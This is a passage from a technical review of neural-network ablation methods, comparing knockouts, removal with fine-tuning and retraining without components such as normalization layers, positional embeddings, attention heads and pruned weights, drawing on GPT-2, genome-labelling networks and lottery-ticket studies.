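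The most direct evidence on massive activations in larger models comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
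| Extra normalization after each layer, and input normalization only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| Gate on each entry of a head's output | 10.0 | 202 |
| One gate for each head | 10.1 | 186 |
| Gate with a fixed setting, the same for every text | 10.1 | 1,922 |

The largest activation shrank by a factor of 7 to 40 in the five designs between the standard one and the fixed gate, and perplexity did not get worse in any of them. The paper gives one result per design, without the spread across random starts, so a difference of 0.1 in perplexity means little, but the results do rule out a large increase. The fixed gate only halved the largest activation, which suggests that a gate has to respond to the text to replace what massive activations do.

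The normalization results suggest a different cause. In a standard model, nothing limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream, and the stream carries a huge value forward until a later layer cancels it. Normalizing each layer's output imposes a limit. In models with this normalization, the first token still attracted about as much attention as before, so the heads were singling it out in some way that didn't require a massive activation.

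*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* does not report the effect of setting massive activations to zero in its own standard model, but that model is similar enough to LLaMA2-7B in design and size for a close comparison. A LLaMA-style model can predict text well without activations that reach the thousands, but a model that has them may fail when they are removed.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) helps explain why it matters that gating is present throughout training. In a billion-parameter model, the gate preserved 74% of the variance of patterns tied to heavily attended tokens, compared with 94.5% for other patterns. It also reduced the training signal that flows back through the first token's value. The gate therefore affects what the network learns as well as what it outputs once trained. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate.

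Each of these experiments gives the model something new, such as a slot, a gate or another normalization layer, rather than just deleting massive activations from the design. Some of these additions can provide what massive activations provided. The experiments show that language models don't need massive activations to predict well, but not that models can do without the steady signal or the control over heads that those activations provide.

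### Removing a path that other parts share

Tian compared knocking out a group of layers with retraining the network without them. Removing the group also removed part of a separate route for information. Each input is a stretch of 4,096 genome positions, and the network must label every position with one of two ancestral populations. People inherit DNA in long pieces, so neighboring positions usually have the same label. In the main simulation, about three quarters of the sequences had a single label throughout.

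The network has nine blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. The blocks use convolutions, which combine signals from a few positions at fixed distances, and the distances double from one block to the next. The convolutions let a label depend on 9 nearby positions with the first block alone and on 2,049 with all nine blocks.

Tian knocked out the eight blocks that extend this range, and separately trained networks that had only the first block.

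| Data | Accuracy lost by knockout | Accuracy lost by retraining | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated genomes | 0.3511 | 0.0423 | 8.3 |
| Real human genomes | 0.2919 | 0.0181 | 16.1 |

Judging by the knockouts, the network depends heavily on distant positions. But a network whose convolutions reach only 9 positions does nearly as well after training from scratch, so it must be getting information about the rest of the sequence in another way. The source is normalization. At position $t$, a normalization layer computes

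$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. In this network, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the whole sequence, so every position's output depends on every other position, however short the convolutions are. Subtracting the mean doesn't destroy the information it contains, because the running total still holds the original signal, and later layers can compare the two.

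Averaging across positions is very useful when most sequences have a single label. Suppose the signal at each position averages 0.04 for one population and −0.04 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A guess based on one position is right 51.6% of the time, and a guess based on nine is right 54.8% of the time. Averaging all 4,096 positions reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/64, about 0.016. If the whole sequence comes from one population, the sign of that average is right 99.5% of the time.

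Tian used signals of this strength in a second, simpler simulation. When labels rarely switched, a network whose convolutions reached 9 positions got 96.7% of labels right, compared with a best possible accuracy of 97.6% using the whole sequence.

This route is easy to overlook because each distant position has so little influence on its own. In the main network, each normalization statistic covers 32,768 numbers, so changing one distant number has roughly 0.00003 times the effect of changing the number at the position itself. But if we add the same amount to all 32,768 numbers, the output doesn't change, because the mean rises by that amount too. The distant numbers' combined effect must therefore be exactly as large as the direct effect, and opposite to it:

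$$\sum_{s \neq t} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s} = -\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Each block contains two normalization layers, and there is one more before the output. The knockout removes 16 of these 19 layers along with the convolutions, and the weights around the other three were trained for the full network. A network trained with only one block also has three normalization layers, but it learns to get the sequence average from them. If this explanation is right, the knockout overstates the importance of the long-range blocks because it also measures the loss of information that the network could have obtained without them.

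### Changing only the normalization

Co-adaptation or redundancy among the blocks could also cause a gap between knockout and retraining. To test whether normalization was responsible, Tian repeated both experiments with five kinds of normalization, keeping the data, the random seeds and the rest of the design the same. All five comparisons used the same simulated task at one level of difficulty.

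| Normalization | Source of the mean and standard deviation in the finished network | Knockout cost | Retraining cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Per position | Channels at one position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch | Fixed values saved from training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Instance | All positions in the sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Group | Channels and all positions | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

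The per-position version has the same channel groups and learned parameters as group normalization. They differ only in whether the mean and standard deviation cover one position or the whole sequence, so this must be what raises the ratio from 1.2 to 9.1. Co-adaptation and redundancy among the blocks can occur in all five designs, but in the three without a route along the sequence they produced a gap of at most 1.3-fold.

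Batch normalization also averages along the sequence during training, but the finished network uses saved values that don't depend on the current input. The ratio for batch normalization was 1.3. The result therefore depends on whether the network can obtain an average of the current sequence when it makes predictions.

The number of weights can't explain the pattern either. Removing eight blocks takes away 88% of the weights in every design, yet retraining recovers most of the lost accuracy only when normalization pools along the sequence. The result held at all five difficulty levels Tian tested, with ratios between 7.2 and 9.1 for group normalization and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the per-position version.

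It is unclear why pooling reduced the damage after retraining from about 0.37 to about 0.04 but barely changed the damage after knockout, which was between 0.41 and 0.47 in all five designs. The result fits Tian's explanation that the knockout cuts the route through normalization, but it would also fit if the full network made little use of that route and relied mostly on its long-range convolutions. In that case, the sequence average would be a redundant source of information that only the retrained network had learned to use, like the ignored input in the two-input network with weights (1, 0).

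In both explanations, normalization is why the network loses little accuracy when retrained without the component, but they differ on what the knockout destroyed. A researcher could help distinguish them by restricting each block's convolutions to the current position and leaving its normalization layers in place. If much of the accuracy remained, the full network must have been using the sequence average.

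The knockouts also misleadingly suggested that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks. In another test, Tian removed only the six blocks with the longest range and measured how much of the network's accuracy above chance survived. As the two populations became more alike, making the task harder, the surviving share fell from 79% to 28% after a knockout, but only from 97% to 90% after retraining.

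### How far the result extends

The gap depends on how often labels switch. As the average number of switches per simulated sequence rose from 0.29 to 9.89, the accuracy lost by training without the long-range blocks rose from 0.045 to 0.169, even with pooling. An average of the whole sequence is less useful when the sequence contains many short pieces. The eightfold and sixteenfold ratios therefore apply to tasks with long runs of one label.

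The sixteenfold figure is also imprecise because its denominator, the damage after retraining, is 0.0181 with a standard deviation of 0.0105 across three runs. Moving that value up or down by one standard deviation changes the ratio to about 10 or 38. All the real genomes came from one chromosome and two populations, and Tian joined pieces of them to make sequences with known labels. On these data, the knockout clearly did far more damage than retraining, but the ratio could be quite different on other data.

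Few published models have this problem. Tian read the code of 13 models that label long sequences and found that two pool the current input along the sequence in the finished network. Transformers usually normalize each position separately. When Tian added pooling to a transformer, its accuracy changed by only about 0.002, because attention already gave every position access to the whole sequence.

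For models that pool in this way, Tian recommends training another network with per-position normalization and repeating the knockout analysis. If the conclusion changes, the original result depended on normalization as well as on the blocks. But the new network has different weights and may use its long-range blocks differently, so it can't show exactly how much of the damage from the original knockout came from normalization and how much from the blocks.

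## Can a component be needed for training and not afterwards?

Knocking out Tian's long-range blocks did far more damage than training without them. Some other components show the opposite pattern. A trained network that loses one of them works almost as well as before after a little further training, while a network that never had it performs worse or fails to train at all. Rats showed this pattern with motor cortex, which they needed to learn a timed lever press but not to perform the press after recovering from the lesion. In neural networks, the best-studied examples are layer normalization and positional embeddings, both standard parts of language models.

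### What layer normalization computes

In GPT-2, layer normalization rescales the input to every attention layer, every feed-forward layer and the final matrix. It uses the same formula as the normalization in Tian's networks, $\gamma(x - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$, but takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from a single token's residual stream, so it can't move information between tokens. The list (2, 4, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so $(x - \mu)/\sigma$ is (−1.22, 0, 1.22), the same result as for (20, 40, 60).

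Dividing by $\sigma$ is the only step in layer normalization that neighboring layers can't absorb into their own weights, because $\sigma$ differs from token to token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes layer normalization from GPT-2 by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. This resembles mean ablation. Zero ablation would make little sense, since each layer gets its whole input through the normalization step.

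### Removing it from GPT-2 one block at a time

Replacing every $\sigma$ at once damaged the models beyond repair. One likely reason is that token vectors differ greatly in length. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Layer normalization shrinks it to the usual size before each layer, but a fixed divisor suited to ordinary tokens leaves it almost ten times too large.

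Baroni and colleagues instead removed the normalization in front of one feed-forward layer, fine-tuned the model for a few steps, and moved on to the next layer. They then did the same for the attention layers, and finally removed the last normalization step. The loss usually jumped after a removal and then settled. An extra penalty during fine-tuning kept $\sigma$ similar across tokens, which makes a fixed number a better substitute for it. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

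As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps with normalization in place. The table gives the loss on new text from OpenWebText, the collection they used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Normalization removed | Removed minus control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
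| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning on this kind of text lowered the loss, and removing normalization reversed part of that improvement, raising the loss by about 0.03 for GPT-2 XL. Without the control, removing normalization would seem to have improved every model.

Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the gap stayed about the same. They concluded that normalization gives a small, lasting benefit. But the control did not include the penalty on $\sigma$, so some of the gap may come from the penalty.

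### Failures on unusual text

GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, compared with 2.47 for the control. Very few cases caused this high average. The model's median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and 99.9% of its losses were below about 49. The remaining 0.1% must therefore have averaged more than 100,000. When Baroni and colleagues left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40, 0.02 above the control. With a fixed divisor, nothing limits the model's logits when an unfamiliar token produces a very large signal, which may be what happened here.

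The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Three units in the last feed-forward layer help explain this. They add about the same amount to every logit, which by itself doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but they also lengthen the residual stream. Normalization then shrinks everything else in the stream, which makes the model less certain. Replacing these units' outputs with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization.

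Removing normalization changed other things that knockout experiments measure. The first token's vector no longer grew unusually long. Self-repair by rescaling became impossible, because the divisor no longer changed when a head was missing.

### Training without normalization from the start

Baroni's models show that a language model can work with a fixed scale, but training one that way from random weights is much harder. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something very similar with transformers that classify ImageNet photographs, replacing each normalization layer with a learned scale and shift that were the same for every input. The larger network reached 61.0% accuracy before its loss went out of control. With normalization, the same design reached 82.3%.

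Two older methods, Fixup and SkipInit, choose the starting weights so that signals stay small early in training. Both let the larger network train without normalization, but it reached only 77.2% accuracy with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit, even after Zhu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each. A third method, σReparam, limits the network's weights throughout training and reached 82.5%. A network can therefore train without normalization and without losing accuracy if something else keeps the signals under control.

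Zhu and colleagues' own solution was to replace normalization with another function, which they call dynamic tanh:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones to just under 1. If the learned number $\alpha$ is 0.5, an input of 0.2 becomes 0.0997 and an input of 50 becomes 1, before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply. Zhu and colleagues chose this shape because layer normalization in trained networks has a similar effect. It transformed about 99% of the values they examined almost linearly and compressed the extreme ones. This also helps explain why a fixed scale works for most tokens after training.

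Language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained with dynamic tanh ended with a loss within 0.01 of that of models trained with normalization. Like the gates and slots in the experiments on massive activations, dynamic tanh is a substitute, so these results don't show that models can be trained without what normalization provides.

Dynamic tanh also doesn't work equally well as a substitute in every setting. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) found that it raised the loss by 10% to 28% in GPT-2-style models of 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters trained on 118 million tokens. With only 1 million tokens, it lowered the smallest model's loss by 27%, because it kept that model from memorizing its training text. In a Llama-style design, two of six runs with dynamic tanh never started learning. Verma's runs were short and used far less text than models of this size normally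 get, so they don't contradict Zhu's results. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes Derf, a successor that does better than layer normalization on new data despite a higher training loss, so its advantage comes from better generalization, not easier training. The paper tested Derf mainly as a replacement, as Zhu and colleagues did with dynamic tanh.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares removal with training from scratch in the same kind of language model, one about the size of GPT-2 with a modified form of attention. It replaced the model's 25 normalization layers one after another during 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the loss rose by 0.009. A model trained from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm ended with a loss 0.11 higher than the fine-tuned model's. Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning, which the BandNorm model did not get.

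### Fading normalization out

If normalization matters mainly for training, it should be possible to phase it out before training ends. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, did this with a gate $g$ that mixes the normalized signal with one multiplied by a fixed scale:

$$\text{output} = g \times \text{normalized signal} + (1 - g) \times \text{fixed-scale signal}.$$

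The models had 1 to 30 million parameters and were trained on simple children's stories. The gate stayed at 1, which meant full normalization, for the first 5% of training and then fell smoothly to 0. The finished models kept only the last normalization step, and their losses were 0.7% to 1.5% higher than normal. The largest had a loss of 1.286 compared with 1.277, a small difference but several times the variation between random starts. These models needed full normalization only briefly, although they had some of it for much of the remaining training.

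Unlike the earlier ones, the last normalization step stops a model from lowering its loss just by enlarging its final signal, because doubling the step's input doesn't change its output. Without that step, doubling the final signal would double the logits. If the right word had a logit of 2 and the only alternative a logit of 0, the right word's probability would rise from 88% to 98%, which would lower the loss even though the model had learned nothing new about the text. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the last step as well, the logits grew rapidly unless they added a penalty that held the final signal near a fixed size.

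They also applied the method to GPT-2, lowering one gate for all the normalization steps together. The models still worked, so those in Baroni's attempt probably broke because the removal was sudden, not because so many steps were removed together. GPT-2 Large without any normalization reached a loss of 2.623, about the same as Baroni's control (2.624), while GPT-2 XL ended 0.05 above its control. The lasting gap that Baroni and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the removal method. The gated method also avoided the failure on The Pile, where GPT-2 XL without normalization had a loss of 2.65.

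### What positional embeddings supply

An attention head compares the content of tokens and takes no account of their order. If someone shuffled the earlier words of a sentence, a single head at the last word would produce the same output. Positional embeddings supply the missing information. Most current language models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each token's query (what it is looking for) and key (what it offers for matching) by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

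$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists $q_i$ and $k_j$, and $R$ is the rotation for one position. Only the distance $j - i$ matters. Suppose the query and key match exactly and each position adds 30 degrees. The score is then at its maximum for the current token, 87% of that for the previous token, 50% for the one before, and zero for the next one back.

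A network without position embeddings can still recover the order of its tokens. If an attention head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and copies a 1 from a marker at the start of the text and a 0 from every other token, its output at position $i$ is $1/i$. Later layers can compute the position from that number.

### Removing positional embeddings late in training

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg and colleagues trained a language model of about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens. They removed its rotary embeddings at a different point in each run and continued training without them, a method they call DroPE. They kept the total number of steps the same in every run.

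| Embeddings removed at step | Steps without embeddings | Perplexity on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (never present) | 16,000 | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 16,000 (never removed) | 0 | 21.72 |

The model that had its rotary embeddings removed after 14,000 steps matched the model that kept them and clearly beat the model that never had them. Rotary embeddings contain no weights, so all four models have the same number of weights and a difference in size can't explain the results.

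The learning rate is a possible confounder. Gelberg and colleagues restarted training for the last 2,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001, more than three times the peak in the original run. The restart may have lowered the loss by itself, so it would have been fairer to compare against a model that kept its embeddings and had the same restart. The restart could account for a small part of the match at 21.7, but it would have to lower perplexity by about 9% to explain the whole advantage over the model that never had embeddings.

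### Why attention to position develops slowly

Gelberg and colleagues trace the poor result of training without positional embeddings to the first training steps. When a text repeats one token, every key is identical without these embeddings, so a head gives every earlier position the same score and spreads its attention evenly. Changing the query or key weights changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The gradient for these weights is therefore exactly zero, and training can't teach the head to attend to a particular position, such as the previous token. With rotary embeddings, the scores differ by distance even when the tokens are identical, so the gradient isn't zero.

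Real texts contain different tokens, but at the start of training their vectors are small random lists that are all close together. To measure a head's preference for certain positions, the paper defines a positional bias

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the chosen numbers $c_{ij}$ add up to zero for each $i$. For a preference for the current token at position 3, we could set them to −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Even attention of one third each contributes 0 to the sum, while attention of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 contributes 0.7.

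The main theorem covers a network without embeddings whose initial token vectors lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of their average. With high probability over the random starting weights, the bias and its gradient are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer. Nearly identical tokens produce nearly even attention, so each layer passes nearly identical outputs to the next, and adding layers doesn't help. Consistent with this, the gradients toward attending to the current or previous token in untrained networks were much smaller without embeddings, especially in deeper layers.

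The theorem applies only to the start of training, and I doubt that a slow start is the whole explanation. The model that lost its embeddings at step 8,000 had presumably developed heads that attend by position by then, and it had four times as long to adjust as the model that lost them at step 14,000. It still ended with a higher perplexity, 22.42 compared with 21.73. Embeddings therefore seem to keep making learning easier well after the start.

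*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) provides separate evidence that the difficulty lies in training. Models with no rotary embeddings, or almost none, trained more slowly and sometimes had spikes in loss. In some designs, rotating as few as 10% of the dimensions matched full rotary embeddings, and normalizing the queries and keys reduced the instability.

### Removal from larger models

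Positional embeddings help a model learn, but they interfere with texts longer than those used in training, because the rotations reach angles that did not occur in training. This is the practical reason for removing them. Gelberg and colleagues hid several labelled numbers in texts twice as long as the training texts and tested whether 500-million-parameter models could find the number with a given label. The model with embeddings never succeeded. The model trained without them from the start found the number 36% of the time, and the model whose embeddings were removed late in training found it 42% of the time.

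They then applied the method to SmolLM, a released model with 360 million parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The model regained 95% of its performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. After the longest run, 120 billion tokens, it averaged 53.4% on six standard tests, up from 53.1% originally. A version with 1.7 billion parameters went from 60.3% to 60.6%. These comparisons lack a control like Baroni's, so the additional training may have hidden a small loss. Llama2-7B also did better on long texts after its embeddings were removed, averaging 26.1 on three tests, compared with 20.0 before and 21.9 with the best method of stretching the embeddings.

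How well a model recovers depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. When SmolLM was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001 without normalized queries and keys, its loss ended at 6.33. Normalizing them brought the final loss down to 2.50, and lowering the learning rate to 0.0003 instead brought it down to 2.53. A researcher who had tried only the first setup would have concluded that SmolLM can't do without its embeddings.

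The largest reported use is in a 9-billion-parameter model that its developer later expanded to 120 billion. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, removed the main rotary embeddings partway through the 9-billion stage, before the final phase of training at a low learning rate. The loss rose by about 0.12 and soon recovered. Most of this model's layers read the text in sequence, so they receive information about order without the embeddings. This makes it an easier case than an ordinary transformer. Shravan did not test the model on longer texts.

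### Three experiments, three answers

The best results for each procedure come from different networks, but together they show how much the answer depends on the experiment.

| Component | Knockout | Removal with fine-tuning | Retraining without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalization | GPT-2 fails when all of it goes at once | Loss 0.01 to 0.07 above the control in GPT-2 | Image classifiers diverge, or lose 5 to 8 points with special starting weights |
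| Positional embeddings | Loss rises by about 0.12 in Shravan's model | Perplexity 21.73, compared with 21.72 | Perplexity 23.77, compared with 21.72 |

GPT-2 as trained needs layer normalization to work. The fine-tuned version that works without it is a different network, whose weights have adjusted to a fixed scale. "Not needed afterwards" therefore means that a short period of further training is enough to produce a network that works without the component.

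The results for positional embeddings break the expected order of costs. The proof that retraining should cost no more than a knockout relies on the knocked-out network being one that the reduced design can express. The same argument applies to any other network the design can express, including the fine-tuned one. If $F$ is the cost after removal with fine-tuning and $R$ is the retraining cost, successful training should give $R \le F$. Converting the perplexities to losses gives

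$$F = \ln\frac{21.73}{21.72} \approx 0.0005, \qquad R = \ln\frac{23.77}{21.72} \approx 0.09.$$

The model reached a perplexity of 21.73 after its positional embeddings were removed, so a model without them can perform that well. A model trained without them from random weights, with the same number of steps and weights, did not reach that perplexity. It also had a higher loss on its training text throughout, so the problem wasn't just poor generalization. The remaining explanation is that the embeddings helped optimization by making good weights easier to reach, and those weights remained good after the embeddings were removed.

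The evidence that layer normalization is needed only for training is less direct. Baroni's models replace normalization with a fixed scale, which can be merged into the neighboring weights, so they show that a GPT-2 without normalization can predict text almost as well as one with it. But the clearest failures to train a network without normalization come from image classifiers, and most of the GPT-2 models still predicted text slightly worse without it, which suggests that normalization may also help a little after training.

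Whether a component is needed for training also depends on the training recipe. An image classifier without normalization diverged under the standard recipe, lost 5 points of accuracy with Fixup, and lost none with σReparam. The language model that never had positional embeddings might catch up with more steps or a better learning rate, in which case the embeddings only speed up training.

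## Can the smaller network left by pruning be trained from the start?

Positional embeddings can help a language model learn and then become unnecessary. The same may be true of ordinary weights, filters, heads and layers. Engineers prune trained networks by removing some of these parts, which reduces the networks' size and the compute needed to run them. They can often remove half or more of a network with little loss of accuracy, usually after some fine-tuning. Either the removed parts were never necessary, or they were necessary only during training, to find good weights for the rest.

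Researchers can test this by training a network of the pruned size and shape from random weights and comparing it with the pruned network. These comparisons have had opposite results, partly because researchers removed different things and partly because they gave the small network different amounts of training.

### Scattered weights and whole structures

Unstructured pruning sets the least important individual weights to zero, and the simplest rule is to remove the smallest. Structured pruning removes whole filters, heads or layers. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 units, so it has 10,000 weights. Removing half of the units leaves a smaller layer with 5,000 weights, which any computer runs faster. Zeroing the 5,000 smallest weights leaves a full-sized grid with zeros in irregular places, which ordinary hardware processes no faster. But unstructured pruning usually does less damage,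 because every unit keeps its most useful connections.

Pruning a network without further training knocks out many components at once. Pruning it and then training it further is removal with fine-tuning, and training the pruned architecture from new random weights is retraining without the components.

### Attention heads in translation models

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, knocked out attention heads in a transformer that translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one. The model has 288 heads: 96 within the encoder, 96 within the decoder, and 96 for attention from the decoder to the encoder. They set the encoder heads to zero one at a time and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score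 significantly, and 4 of those 8 raised it.

Removing many heads together did more harm. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly the loss responded to a slight change in each head's strength, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. They could remove about 20% before quality dropped noticeably, but removing more made it fall sharply. Most heads were therefore dispensable only while the others remained. Some layers also needed several heads. Keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the encoder lowered BLEU by 13.6 points.

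Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by training the model while they pruned it. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training a finished English-to-Russian model with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0).$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Closing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't take over the encoder's functions. Within the encoder, however, heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations as other heads were removed. A pruned head may therefore have had a useful function that another head could learn.

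They then pruned heads from all three kinds of attention, which had 144 heads in total, and trained new models with as many heads in each layer as pruning had left. The full model scored 29.6.

| Heads left, out of 144 | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The models trained from scratch did worse at every size, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. But they don't state how long the new models trained, and the pruned ones had a full training run plus the pruning phase. The extra training could explain part of the difference. Even if it doesn't, most of the heads were later pruned, and having them during training gave only a modest advantage.

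*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to give one reason why so many heads can be removed. In the model, an attention layer with $H$ heads is trained on data containing $F$ hidden features. About $H - F$ heads can then be removed, which leaves roughly one per feature. With 16 heads and 5 features, about 11 could be removed.

### Small image classifiers trained from random weights

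In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that the large network is often unnecessary. (This is not the group that tested dropout in language models.) They took published pruning methods for image classifiers and trained each pruned design from random weights under two budgets. The first gave the small network as many passes through the data as the large network had received. Each pass takes less computation in a small network, so the second allowed extra passes until the total computation matched, though on ImageNet it never more than doubled the number of passes.

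| Network and images | What was removed | Intact | Pruned and fine-tuned | Scratch, same passes | Scratch, extra passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 93.63% | 93.41% | 93.62% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Filters | 73.31% | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | Half of the channels | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

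When whole filters or channels were removed, training the smaller network from scratch matched or beat fine-tuning, though the result sometimes depended on how long it was trained. One pruned version of VGG-16 lost 1.23 points of accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Trained from scratch with the same number of passes, it lost 2.75 points, but with extra passes it scored 0.21 points higher than the intact network. A researcher who had tried only the shorter training would have concluded that the removed filters were needed for training.

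Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is valuable mainly for the design it finds, meaning the number of channels in each layer, rather than the weights it keeps. When they removed 60% of the channels in VGG-16, one late layer kept only about 48 of its 512 channels, while three early layers kept nearly all of theirs. The pattern was almost the same in all five runs. For VGG networks, these designs could match the accuracy of networks pruned by the same proportion in every layer with as few as a fifth of the weights. For residual networks, they were sometimes no better than uniform pruning. So a smaller network trained from scratch may not need the removed channels, but its design may still come from pruning the large network.

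In the exception shown in the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues removed scattered weights on ImageNet, and training from scratch usually fell short even with extra passes. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same for a translation transformer and ResNet-50. The result for structured pruning may also depend on the method. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, which at the same time adapt the weights and the choice of what to remove, beat training from random weights.

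### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a small network can be trained on its own if it has the right starting weights. They trained a network, removed the weights that were smallest in magnitude, and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. Suppose four weights start at 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and end at 0.9, 0.05, −0.7 and 0.1. Removing the smaller half leaves the first and third, which go back to 0.5 and 0.3. Frankle and Carbin then trained the reduced network. As a control, they also trained a network with the same weights removed but new random starting values for the rest.

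Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, so that seven rounds left about 21%. In a small network for handwritten digits, the version cut to 21% of its weights and reset to its original starting values learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. Networks reset this way could be cut to about 3% of their weights before their accuracy fell below the full network's, while the control fell below it at about 21%. They called these reduced networks "winning tickets" because their connections had drawn lucky starting values.

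The weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights did, so their initial values were not lucky simply because they were close to the final ones. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks train well because they contain many possible tickets. They didn't test this, but if it is true, the removed weights would have helped by raising the chance that the network contained a winning ticket, even if the finished network never used them.

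### Reconciling the two results

Liu and colleagues' small networks did well with new random weights, while Frankle and Carbin's did not. The step size, or learning rate, explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the individual weights from VGG-16, then trained the smaller network on CIFAR-10 from either its original starting weights or new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 92.75% accuracy and the new ones 92.07%. At the usual rate of 0.1, the results were 93.74% and 93.72%. The original weights helped only at the lower rate, where both networks were less accurate than at the higher one. When Liu and colleagues removed whole filters instead, the original weights didn't help at either rate.

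Frankle and Carbin found the same sensitivity in VGG-19, but they restored the effect at the higher rate by starting with tiny steps and gradually increasing them, a procedure called warmup. They also removed many more weights. They confirmed that new random weights were good enough at 80% removal, but beyond that the starting values mattered. With warmup, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights remaining. They attribute this to the spare capacity of a very large network, which can lose most of its weights before a lucky start becomes important.

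In larger networks, a pruned network could fall short of the full one even when retrained from its original starting values. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reset the surviving weights to their initial values. After retraining, the reduced network reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and hardly better than the 73.4% it reached from new random values. But when they reset the weights to their values from early in training, reduced networks matched the full one.

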